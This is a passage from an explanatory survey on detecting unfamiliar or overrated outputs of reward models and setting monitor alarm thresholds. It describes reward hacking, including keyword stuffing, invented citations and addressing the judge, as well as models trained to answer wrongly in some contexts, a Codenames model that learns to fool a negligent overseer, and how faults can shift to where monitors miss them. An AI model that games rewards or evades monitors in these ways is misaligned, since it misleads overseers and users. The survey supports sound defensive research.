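| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, other reasoning tasks | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 points and nearly removed the decline. The paper's own figures show that accuracy with caution still fell 1.5 points from its peak, although the paper claims that it rises steadily with n. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward worked best. The reward model was so misleading on BigBench-Hard that the most typical of 512 answers was right 13 times as often as the one with the highest reward.

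Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 81.0% when the predictor imitated the reward model's own features, but at most 74.9% when it imitated a random network, whatever the strength of the penalty. A random network may respond to differences unrelated to the quality of an answer. Simple predictors also gave higher accuracy than larger ones built like the reward model (81.3–82.2%, against 78.4–80.2%), even though their error was about twice as large. Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor that is too good also predicts the features of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

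In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it down to 996th. The answer also didn't use the format the prompt required for the final number, which Yu and colleagues think is probably why it looked unfamiliar. If so, some of the improvement may come from rejecting answers in the wrong format, which a few lines of code could do.

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n when the true reward is a linear function of an answer's features, and that its advantage grows at least in proportion to √(log n). They describe the conditions as somewhat strong.

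This experiment did not test everything an overseer needs. Best-of-n only compares the errors of answers to the same prompt, so the results don't show that a single alarm threshold would work across prompts. The main tests also report accuracy rather than how well the error separates familiar from unfamiliar answers. In addition, the predictor learned what the policy usually writes rather than what the reward model's labellers judged. If the policy usually wrote in German, the predictor would treat German answers as typical even if the reward model had been trained only on English.

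Subtracting the error from the reward also penalises good but unusual responses. This does little harm in best-of-n, because there is usually a more ordinary response to choose. A company monitoring single summaries should keep the reward and the error as separate scores.

### Training on artificial outliers

A detector trained only on familiar text has no unfamiliar examples to help it locate the boundary between the two. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B to generate such examples. For near-OOD text, the prompt included familiar examples for the model to depart from. For far-OOD text, the model first wrote a few examples of another kind of task, then used them as a guide for writing more. After filtering out repetitive and low-quality texts, they trained a classifier to distinguish the synthetic outliers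 from familiar text.

They then tested it on real outliers. The figures are FPR@95 by the usual convention, so lower is better. The last column gives results for a classifier trained on real examples of the same outliers, which a developer would rarely have.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Energy | Artificial outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web comments | Mathematics problems | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
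| Web comments | Film reviews | 70.4% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Web comments | Machine-written hate speech | 84.9% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Answers about unethical behaviour | Answers about sexual content, drugs or weapons | 92.5% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Answers about unethical behaviour | Answers with discrimination or hate speech | 92.9% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

With artificial outliers, the detector did much better than energy in every row, but it still missed more than half of the outliers in the last two rows. Its miss rate in those rows was high even with real examples, because harmful answers on different subjects have a lot in common.

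Abbas and colleagues also tried the method on a reward model, Starling-RM-7B-alpha, in one of the few direct tests. The model picked the better response in 98% of RewardBench's chat comparisons but only 58% of its reasoning comparisons. They left the reward model unchanged and trained one small output layer on its internal representation to separate chat from artificial examples of reasoning tasks. The layer classified 94.8% of real test examples correctly, compared with 95.2% when trained on real examples. A developer could use it to ignore the reward model's score whenever the layer detects code or mathematics.

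This result is useful, but the detection test was easy because code looks very different from chat. The test also depended on a benchmark that had already shown where the reward model was weak. The layer learned to recognise reasoning tasks rather than the reward model's mistakes, so it would also flag the 58% of reasoning comparisons that the reward model gets right.

The company could ask a language model to write German summaries, summaries of legal contracts and summaries in verse, and train a detector on these. It is less clear whether that detector would notice a kind of summary nobody had thought to request, but some evidence suggests it might. Abbas and colleagues trained a classifier on artificial hate speech and mathematics problems, and it also detected every programming problem in the test at the 95% threshold, though it had never trained on any.

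### Asking people about outliers found in use

A system in use encounters real outliers, and developers can have people label some of them. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2025) divides these outliers into two kinds. Some are familiar things in an unfamiliar form, such as a noisy photograph of a dog, which the classifier should still recognise. Others belong to no known category, and the classifier should reject them. For a reward model, a German summary of a forum post is closer to the first kind, since someone who reads German can still judge it. A knitting pattern sent to the model by mistake is an example of the second.

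To choose which outputs people should label, the method calculates how training on each unlabelled example with its predicted label would change the classifier's weights. It subtracts the average change for familiar examples, finds the main direction in which the remaining changes vary, and gives high scores to examples whose changes lie far along that direction. People then label the examples with the highest scores, those nearest the boundary of familiar data, or some of each. Examples that fit a known category are used to improve the classifier, and those that fit none are used to train a separate detector.

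Bai and colleagues tested this mainly on images. Their unlabelled pool was 40% ordinary pictures from ten categories, 50% noisy versions of such pictures and 10% pictures of other things, such as textures or house numbers. With 1,000 labels collected in one round, they report 5.82% higher accuracy on the noisy pictures than SCONE, the leading earlier method, which used the pool without having people label any of it. The average FPR@95 for the pictures of other things was 15.16% lower.

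An advantage of this approach for a reward model is that a human judgement on a German summary both shows that German summaries have appeared and starts training the reward model to judge them. But people can label a new kind of output only after it appears in the pool, so the company would have no protection when the first German summaries arrived. The pool in the experiment also had an unusually high proportion of outliers. If only one output in 10,000 were unfamiliar, many of the 1,000 labels might go to ordinary outputs that happened to have high scores.

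### Looking inside the policy

A summary may look normal even though the policy produced it in an abnormal way. For example, a policy might summarise honestly unless the poster is a landlord, and then leave out facts in the landlord's favour. These summaries could read like any other. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead looks for unusual activity inside the policy, in the hope that a different internal process will be detectable there.

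Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. They fitted the detectors to the models' internal features in one environment and checked whether the detectors flagged cases from a substantially different one. They tried many kinds of features and scoring methods. Some detectors separated anomalies from normal cases very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks.

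This makes it hard for the company to choose a detector. It could pick the one that works best on a fault it planted itself, but that detector might fail on the fault it actually had. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be useful when the stakes are low, and that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

A narrower approach is to look for signs of a known kind of misbehaviour. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) is mainly a study of uncertainty, but it also tests whether a language model's internal features reveal reward hacking, in which a response exploits the scoring method without doing the task well. The test used 100 pairs of responses, each made up of one response that cheated and one that didn't on the same task. The pairs covered 33 methods of cheating, such as stuffing a response with keywords, inventing citations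 or telling the judge to award a high mark.

They gave the finished responses to three open language models and recorded each model's internal features at the end of each response. They computed the average difference in these features between cheating and genuine responses across 70 pairs, then found the words each model associates most closely with that difference. These included "bizarre" and "ironically" for Google's Gemma 4, and "joke" and "fake" for Mistral's Magistral. They used the top 15 words to define a direction in the model's representation and scored other responses by how far they lay along it.

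| Model | AUROC, unseen cheating methods | AUROC, 30 pairs held back | AUROC from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 92.6% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 92.8% | 91.9% | 59.3% |
| Magistral | 91.4% | 90.2% | 59.3% |

To test the direction on unseen cheating methods, Braun and colleagues removed every example of one method, rebuilt the direction from the rest and tested it on the removed examples. This is a stronger test than most in this field, because a detector that had only memorised particular tricks would have failed it. Building the direction still required labelled pairs. It was best at detecting cheating that looks absurd, such as a sentence addressed to the judge, and worst at detecting plausible invented citations and excessive politeness. Braun and colleagues conclude that the direction doesn't reveal an intention to cheat, since the models were processing responses they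 hadn't generated, and that it misses cheating that doesn't look strange.

Detectors trained on labels can transfer badly. In the same paper, Braun and colleagues trained several small classifiers on the models' internal features to predict which answers to one benchmark were wrong. On other benchmarks, the average AUROC of the linear and multilayer classifiers fell by 10 to 22 points. A high AUROC on the faults used for training is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch new ones.

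### What no detector can guarantee

Being unfamiliar is different from being wrong, so a better detector of unfamiliarity would flag the correct German summary more reliably but still accept an English summary that swaps the debtor and the creditor.

Detecting unfamiliar outputs also has a mathematical limit. Any detector accepts some set of outputs as familiar, and its miss rate for a new kind of output is the share that falls within this set. Unless the detector accepts only exact copies of its training examples, some kind of unfamiliar output could fall entirely within the set, and the detector would miss all of it. Collecting more familiar examples doesn't remove this possibility, because they don't show where unfamiliar outputs will appear. A guaranteed detection rate therefore requires an assumption about how the outputs will change.

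The best detector for one change can be useless for another. Suppose familiar summaries are usually about 100 words long, but some are much shorter or longer. If the new summaries are translations that run to 150 words, the best rule based on length flags long ones. If they instead come from a policy that has learned to write exactly 100 words every time, the best rule flags summaries of exactly 100 words, which a distance-based detector would score as the most normal.

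Even with perfect knowledge of how the outputs changed, a detector can't fully separate familiar from unfamiliar outputs when the two overlap. Suppose half of a new policy's summaries are indistinguishable from the old policy's and the other half are unmistakably different. A detector that accepts 95% of the old summaries will also accept 95% of the new ones that look the same, so it misses at least 47.5% of the new policy's summaries. Its AUROC can't exceed 75%, even with more data.

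Ganguly and colleagues prove what their nearest-neighbour measures can detect under particular assumptions. If 30% of harmful prompts lie outside the region that harmless prompts occupy, then with enough reference data one measure places 30% of the harmful prompts outside it, and the other 70% look normal. If both kinds of prompt occupy the same region, but harmful prompts fall in some parts of it more often than harmless ones do, another measure is lower on average for harmful prompts. The company could use such an average to detect that this month's summaries differ from last month's, but not to identify which summaries are bad.

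The T3 paper responds to the objection with cases where the assumption holds. One attack, called HILL, disguises harmful requests as students' questions so that they resemble innocent ones. T3 still detected it with an AUROC of 98%, and flagged only 4.4% of harmless prompts when it caught 95% of the attacks. An attack that looks ordinary to a reader may therefore be unusual in its features. The paper also argues that every safety method depends on its training data, including classifiers trained on known harms. This is a fair reply to critics who prefer those classifiers, but it doesn't help with changes that neither method covers.

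Of the other detectors, those that use artificial outliers work if real outliers resemble the ones a language model was asked to write, and those that use labels collected during use work if future outliers resemble current ones. Developers can test these assumptions by holding out whole kinds of outlier, as Braun and colleagues did with cheating methods, but only for kinds they already know about.

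Ganguly and colleagues propose using a low-compute detector for clear outliers and a reasoning model for cases near the boundary. This approach is weakest on outputs well inside the boundary. For example, a fluent English summary that reverses who owes the rent may look so normal that neither the detector nor the reasoning model examines it. The reward model's score is then the only check before the summary reaches the user.

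## Outputs optimised to score well

Best-of-n sampling and training are the hardest tests of a reward model, because both favour the outputs that it overrates.

Suppose 1% of the policy's summaries are unlike anything people have judged, and the reward model overrates a tenth of those so badly that they outscore every ordinary summary. A random summary has a 0.1% chance of being one of these overrated ones. The chance that the highest-scoring of n summaries is one of them is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 4% when n is 43 and 40% when n is 512, although neither the policy nor the reward model has changed. Reinforcement learning can go further and make a rare kind of summary the policy's usual output.

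Even ordinary errors make high scores misleading. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through a simple case in which the score is the true quality plus independent random noise. If quality and noise vary equally, a summary that scores 2 points above the mean is on average only 1 point better than the mean. Selecting for the score still improves quality, but quality rises only half as much as the score. Noise of this kind can't explain why quality eventually falls, but unusually large errors on unfamiliar outputs can.

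### How quality rises and then falls

To measure the fall without paying for many human judgements, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, optimised a policy against each one, and used the gold model to score the results.

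They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the responses that the optimised policy writes. If each of those responses has become 20 times as likely, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3. For best-of-n sampling, it depends only on n:

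KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Writing d for √KL, they found that two formulas fit the gold scores:

- **Best-of-n:** true quality = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** true quality = d(α − β ln d)

The original policy has a quality of 0. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Both vary with the reward model and the method. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, chosen only for illustration, the best-of-n formula gives:

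| n | KL | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 512 | 5.24 | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.40 |

Quality peaks at 0.83 near n = 43 and falls to 0.72 by n = 512. The reward model's score keeps rising, so it can't be used to tell when quality has peaked. The curve is fairly flat near the top, and stopping at n = 16 would lower quality by only 0.03 from its peak. A company that doesn't know where its peak lies should therefore choose a small n.

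At twice the value of d where each method peaks, best-of-n has lost its whole gain, while reinforcement learning keeps 61% of its peak gain, whatever the constants in the two formulas. Reinforcement learning usually moves the policy much further, though, so this doesn't make it safer. KL grows roughly with ln n in best-of-n, but with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning without a penalty.

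Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to n = 60,000. That is better evidence than a close fit to data they had already seen. They also found that:

- larger reward models and more labels both led to higher true quality;
- with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance;
- a larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL.

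A company with 1,000 judgements should need fewer labels than the second finding implies if it starts from a good existing reward model, because the reward models in that finding started from GPT-3-era language models.

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward based on how far the policy has moved from the original, measured by KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early, and it did not improve quality at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

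Training directly on preferences doesn't avoid overoptimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than that the exact formula is right.

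The number of labelled comparisons limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a law in which the best attainable quality grows roughly with √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once K passes roughly ln M, more optimisation doesn't improve quality and may reduce it. In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies at most about doubling n.

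The theory makes a strong simplifying assumption that the quality of different responses is drawn independently from a bell curve. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter model labelled data for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the law still explained 97–99% of the variation.

### Ensembles under optimisation

An ensemble of reward models makes errors harder to exploit, because a response may have to get an undeservedly high score from several models instead of one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The third is similar to the caution method, which subtracts a prediction error.

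Suppose five reward models, adjusted to a common zero, score two summaries:

| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound summary | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Overrated summary | 4.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The average picks the overrated summary, because one badly mistaken member outweighs the other four. The two more cautious rules pick the sound one.

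Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with open models. They optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same data and differing only in their random seeds. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels, since people often disagree at about that rate. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with the flipped labels (the paper's abstract gives 70%). Neither taking the lowest score in the ensemble nor penalising disagreement between the reward models led to overoptimisation, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy.

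These gains apply at n = 12,500, where a single reward model may be well past its peak. A developer who stopped at that peak would gain less from switching to an ensemble.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules only reduced overoptimisation, but combining them with a small KL penalty removed it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and this lowered quality.

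Flipping labels at random is also an easy test, because it leaves out the biases that real labellers share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward model errors but did not eliminate it, because the members made similar errors. Ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, as the members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles did.

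Pretraining reward models separately takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on combining several expert networks into one reward model, describes options that take less. It cites one comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted exploitation better than ensembles of output heads, and another study in which averaging the weights of several reward models produced one that was more reliable on unfamiliar outputs.

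### Errors that every judge shares

An analysis from August 2026 shows how much shared errors matter. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J judges whose errors each have variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between any two judges' errors. The judges could be reward models or prompted language models. Once their scores are on a common scale:

- variance of the average score's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)
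- expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores around their average. For five judges with σ² = 1:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The error variance of the judges' average and the disagreement among the judges always add up to σ², the error variance of a single judge. If individual judges are equally accurate in each case, they therefore disagree least when their average is least reliable. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 judges is only about as reliable as that of two independent ones.

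Selection then magnifies the remaining error. If the ensemble picks the best of n responses and its errors follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the winner's ensemble score and its true quality is at most √(2v ln n), ignoring any offset shared by every response to the prompt. Here v is the error variance of the average, and the gap for any one winner can be larger. For n = 512 and an error variance of 1 per judge, this limit is 3.5 for one judge, 2.7 for five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.6 for five judges with independent errors.

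The judges' scores alone can't reveal the shared error. If all five give a summary a score of 3, its quality may be 3, or its quality may be 0 and all five may overrate it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores can separate these possibilities without further assumptions.

The company therefore needs an outside measure of quality. A single stronger language model isn't enough, because the company couldn't tell that model's mistakes from an error shared by all the other judges. Afrin and Shihab recommend two measures with independent errors, such as an exact check by a program and a separate judge. For forum summaries, which no program can fully check, the company could use independent judgements from two people who have read the original post. Their errors would also need to be independent, which they wouldn't be if both people had the same mistaken idea of tenancy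 law.

### When caution might backfire

In June 2026, *Pessimism's Paradox* reported that keeping a policy close to familiar outputs before further training can make later exploitation worse.

The researchers used DPO to train three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy on a fixed set of preferences, with a weak, medium or strong constraint to stay close to the original policy. They then trained each copy against an ensemble of three reward models on school mathematics problems with known answers. They measured damage by how far, and for how long, the relative change in reward exceeded the relative change in accuracy. The damage was 31.1 with the weak constraint, 43.0 with the medium and 145.8 with the strong.

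The paper's explanation is that a strong setting makes the policy's responses less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training data. Its measurements don't support this well. The policies' entropy, a measure of how unpredictable their word choices are, was nearly identical after the first stage. Responses from the most conservative copy were the closest to the training data, although the ensemble's scores for them differed slightly more.

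The design also makes the result hard to interpret:

- With only three settings, the damage would rise in this order one time in six by chance.
- The same setting controlled the penalty in the second stage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first.
- The reward models learned from general chat preferences, while the test of true quality was mathematics.

This is weak evidence that caution causes exploitation, but it is a reason not to assume that a conservatively trained policy will be safe to optimise further. If the result holds up, it would also be a problem for alarms based on distance, because the policy that was later damaged most had started with the most familiar responses.

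### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

A reward model goes out of date when the policy stops producing the kind of response that people judged. Developers could pay for new judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead proposes reusing the old ones through importance weighting, which gives more weight to the response pairs that the current policy would be more likely to produce.

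The weight of a pair is the product of two ratios, one for each response. Each ratio is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the original one. If one response has become twice as likely and the other three times as likely, the pair has a weight of six. If both have become half as likely, the weight is a quarter.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a gold reward model in place of human judges. They trained a policy of about a billion parameters and paused twice to retrain the reward model on the same labels, reweighted. The policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

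Much of the gain seems to come from another change, which was to measure the KL penalty from the latest policy after each retraining instead of from the original one. This let the policy move further. In a separate comparison with one run per method, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Weakening the ordinary penalty instead didn't match the full method.

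They also had to flatten the weights, because long responses can produce extreme ratios. They raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 6 into 1.002 and a weight of a million into 1.014. The correction they applied was therefore much milder than the one the theory prescribes.

Like recalibration, reweighting old labels can't help with German summaries if nobody has judged any. Moving the penalty's reference point also lets the policy drift further from the labelled data each round.

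Another remedy is to find the reward model's errors before the policy does. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, present a method called Adv-RM:

1. They train a second policy to write responses that the target reward model scores above average but another reward model scores very low.
2. They keep the responses on which the two reward models disagree far more than usual.
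3. They pair each one with an ordinary response, label the ordinary response as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data.
4. They retrain the target reward model from scratch and repeat the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

Policies trained with the resulting reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary reward models. The best quality they reached in simulated tests rose only slightly, so the main benefit is that training can run longer before quality falls. Computing time tripled, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

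Nobody checks the labels in step 3, so Adv-RM could train a reward model to reject a good response that only one of the two models scored highly. This seems uncommon, because when people reviewed responses that the method had found for three leading reward models, they agreed in 79–100% of cases that the highly scored response was worse than the alternative. A more serious weakness, which Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method can miss bad responses that both reward models overrate.

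The experiments also help explain why disagreement works in some tests and fails in others. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05 among ordinary responses, which made disagreement useless for ranking them, but −0.70 among the responses found by the search. An overseer should treat very high disagreement as a warning and ignore small differences in it.

### Keeping the monitor separate from training

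If a monitor's scores never influence the policy, the monitor faces only ordinary distribution shift. Some outputs become unfamiliar as users ask new questions and developers update the policy, but nothing specifically favours the outputs that the monitor overrates. Once developers use the scores to select outputs or train the policy, selection and training do favour those outputs.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* demonstrates the second situation on a small scale, using a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A language model gives a clue, and a program guesses words until it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses before that. During training, the model's reward was an overseer's estimate of this score. A "negligent" overseer ignored two of the four bad words.

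| Overseer used in training | Overseer's score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Negligent | 4.22 | 2.78 |
| Negligent, with an added reward for fooling it | 4.00 | 1.73 |

The model trained with the negligent overseer got a higher score than the one trained with the accurate overseer, but played worse. Adding a reward for fooling the overseer lowered true quality by more than a point, but lowered the overseer's score by only 0.22. The negligent overseer didn't score the model trained with the accurate one, so the experiment can't show how much of the overstatement came from optimisation.

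The company could use one reward model for training and another for monitoring. How well this works depends on how different their errors are. If the errors follow a bell curve with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, then when the training model overrates a response by 2 points, the monitor will overrate it by 1 point on average. Building the two reward models from different language models and with different labellers should lower the correlation, as with the members of an ensemble.

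Bukharin and colleagues found that responses that fooled one leading reward model transferred weakly or not at all to others. This is encouraging, but the low transfer was partly a result of their method, which searched for responses that two reward models scored differently.

The separation weakens when alarms lead to retraining. Suppose 60% of training runs produce a policy with a fault that the monitor catches, 20% produce one with a fault that it misses, and 20% produce a sound policy. The company discards every policy that sets off the alarm and trains again until one passes. Half of the policies that pass will have a fault that the monitor misses. Retraining reduces the share of faulty policies from 80% to 50%, but the monitor can't detect any of the faults that remain.

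This is still much weaker pressure than training on the monitor's scores. Ten training runs give the company ten chances to pick a policy that the monitor overrates, while the reinforcement learning runs by Ackermann and colleagues used up to 300,000 scored samples. The pressure depends on what the company does after an alarm:

| Response to an alarm | Effect on the monitor's independence |
|---|---|
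| Someone finds and removes the cause, such as a faulty reward | Very little, unless the company keeps trying fixes until the alarm stops |
| The company discards the policy and trains another | Some loss with each attempt |
| People judge the flagged outputs, and their labels enter training | The policy isn't rewarded for fooling the monitor, but faults the monitor misses get no labels |
| The alarm becomes a penalty in the reward | The monitor is now part of the training signal |

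Having people judge flagged outputs is safer than using the alarm as a penalty, but it still concentrates the remaining faults where the monitor can't detect them. After several rounds, the alarm rate could fall because the policy has improved or because its faults have moved to outputs the monitor doesn't flag.

The company can check whether the policy has improved or the monitor is missing more faults by having people judge a random sample of the outputs that passed, before and after each retraining. If alarms become rarer and the share of bad outputs among those that pass doesn't rise, the policy has probably improved. If that share rises, some faults have probably moved to where the monitor misses them. A second monitor could reduce the amount of human judging needed, but if the company starts choosing policies by its scores, that monitor will gradually lose its independence too.

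## Setting alarm thresholds and handling flagged outputs

The company needs one alarm for low scores and another for unfamiliar outputs, because what it should do with a summary depends on both:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | Show it to the user, and have people check a random sample | Hold it until a person or a stronger judge has read it |
| **Low score** | Reject it and generate another | Generate another, and ask a person if that one looks unfamiliar too |

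A low score on a familiar summary is the reward model's most dependable warning, so the company can act on it without human review. Reviewers should spend most of their time on unfamiliar summaries with high scores, which would otherwise go straight to users. An unfamiliar summary with a low score may still be a correct summary written in German, but generating another one is easy. If every attempt looks unfamiliar, the post itself is probably unusual.

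The low-score alarm only works if the score has a fixed zero, as the output of a pass/fail head does.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a company screens a million outputs, 1% of which are out-of-distribution (OOD), with the energy detector that LeVine and colleagues tested on translated summaries. The detector accepts 95% of normal outputs and 71.46% of OOD ones.

- Of the 990,000 normal outputs, it flags 5%, or 49,500.
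- Of the 10,000 OOD outputs, it flags 2,854 and lets 7,146 through.

Only 2,854 of the 52,354 alarms are real, or about 5%. If each takes two minutes to review, people will spend about 1,745 hours on them, or 37 minutes for every OOD output they find. The outputs that pass aren't much safer than the original million, since 0.75% of them are OOD, down from 1%.

LeVine and colleagues don't define FPR@95, so this calculation assumes the usual convention. If they meant instead that the detector catches 95% of OOD outputs and wrongly flags 71.46% of normal ones, there would be 9,500 real alarms and 707,454 false ones. They also measured it on pairs of summaries, so each output in this calculation would be a pair.

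The result depends heavily on the detector and on how common OOD outputs are:

| Share of outputs that are OOD | OOD outputs caught | Normal outputs flagged | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.54% | 5% | 49,500 | 2,854 | 5.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 49,500 | 9,000 | 15.4% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 49,500 | 10,000 | 16.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 4,950 | 9,000 | 64.5% |
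| 10% | 28.54% | 5% | 45,000 | 28,540 | 38.8% |

When out-of-distribution (OOD) outputs are rare, even a detector that catches all of them produces mostly false alarms if it also flags 5% of normal outputs. Reducing false alarms then does more to make each alarm likely to be correct than catching the last few OOD outputs. When OOD outputs are common, the original detector's alarms are more likely to be correct, but it misses 71,460 OOD outputs.

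The general rule is

odds that an alarm is real = odds before the alarm × (share of OOD outputs caught / share of normal outputs flagged)

For the original detector, this is 1/99 × 28.54/5, or odds of about 1 to 17.

### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold catches more OOD outputs but causes more false alarms, so the right setting depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a review costs £1 and a bad summary that reaches a user costs £30. Reviewing flagged summaries saves money if more than one in 30 is bad. With the original detector, one in 18 flagged summaries is OOD. If half of those are correct German summaries and nearly all the false alarms are good summaries, only about one in 37 flagged summaries is bad, so reviewing them would cost more than it saves.

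Google DeepMind took a similar approach to detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of three error rates: the false alarm rate on ordinary requests (weight 50), the miss rate (weight 5), and the false alarm rate on harmless questions about cybersecurity (weight 2). The first weight is high because attacks are very rare, so one extra percentage point of false alarms affects far more people than one extra point of misses. If 1% of requests were attacks, one missed attack would count about as much as ten false alarms on ordinary requests.

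Developers can also set a limit on false alarms and catch as much as possible within it. Anthropic did this for classifiers that block answers about chemical weapons (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). It allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on real conversations with several turns, and by at most 5 points on a set of harmless questions that models tend to refuse. Within these limits and one other, it chose the thresholds that blocked the most jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

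The company can set a review limit more easily than a cost. If its reviewers can read 500 of every 50,000 summaries, it can flag the most unfamiliar 1%.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction, which Pan and colleagues used to put intervals around scores, can also set a threshold with a guaranteed maximum false alarm rate. The company runs its detector on 999 familiar summaries that it kept out of training and uses the 990th-lowest unfamiliarity score as the threshold. When a new familiar summary is ranked with these, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

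The 1% is an average over the possible sets of 999 summaries. For any one set, the long-run false alarm rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

This guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. A detector that gave every summary a random score would satisfy it and catch only 1% of German summaries. To limit misses, the company needs examples of the problem. With 99 summaries that reverse who owes money to whom, it could flag every new summary that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of them. On average, at most 5% of new summaries with the same fault would then pass. This threshold might also flag most sound summaries, since the second guarantee doesn't limit false alarms.

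As with the intervals, both guarantees no longer hold when new summaries differ from the ones used to set the threshold. Suppose the forum opens a section for landlords, whose posts are longer and harder to summarise. If 4% of the sound summaries of these posts exceed the old threshold, the false alarm rate there is 4% rather than 1%. The guarantee on misses also fails if a new policy reverses debts in more fluent language than the 99 examples did.

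A change in the alarm rate can at least show that something has shifted. If the company expects about 50 alarms in 5,000 summaries and gets 150, its summaries have probably changed. People should read some of the flagged summaries to find out what changed before the company raises the threshold. Raising it just to return the rate to 1% would treat whatever is new as normal.

### Human review and refusal

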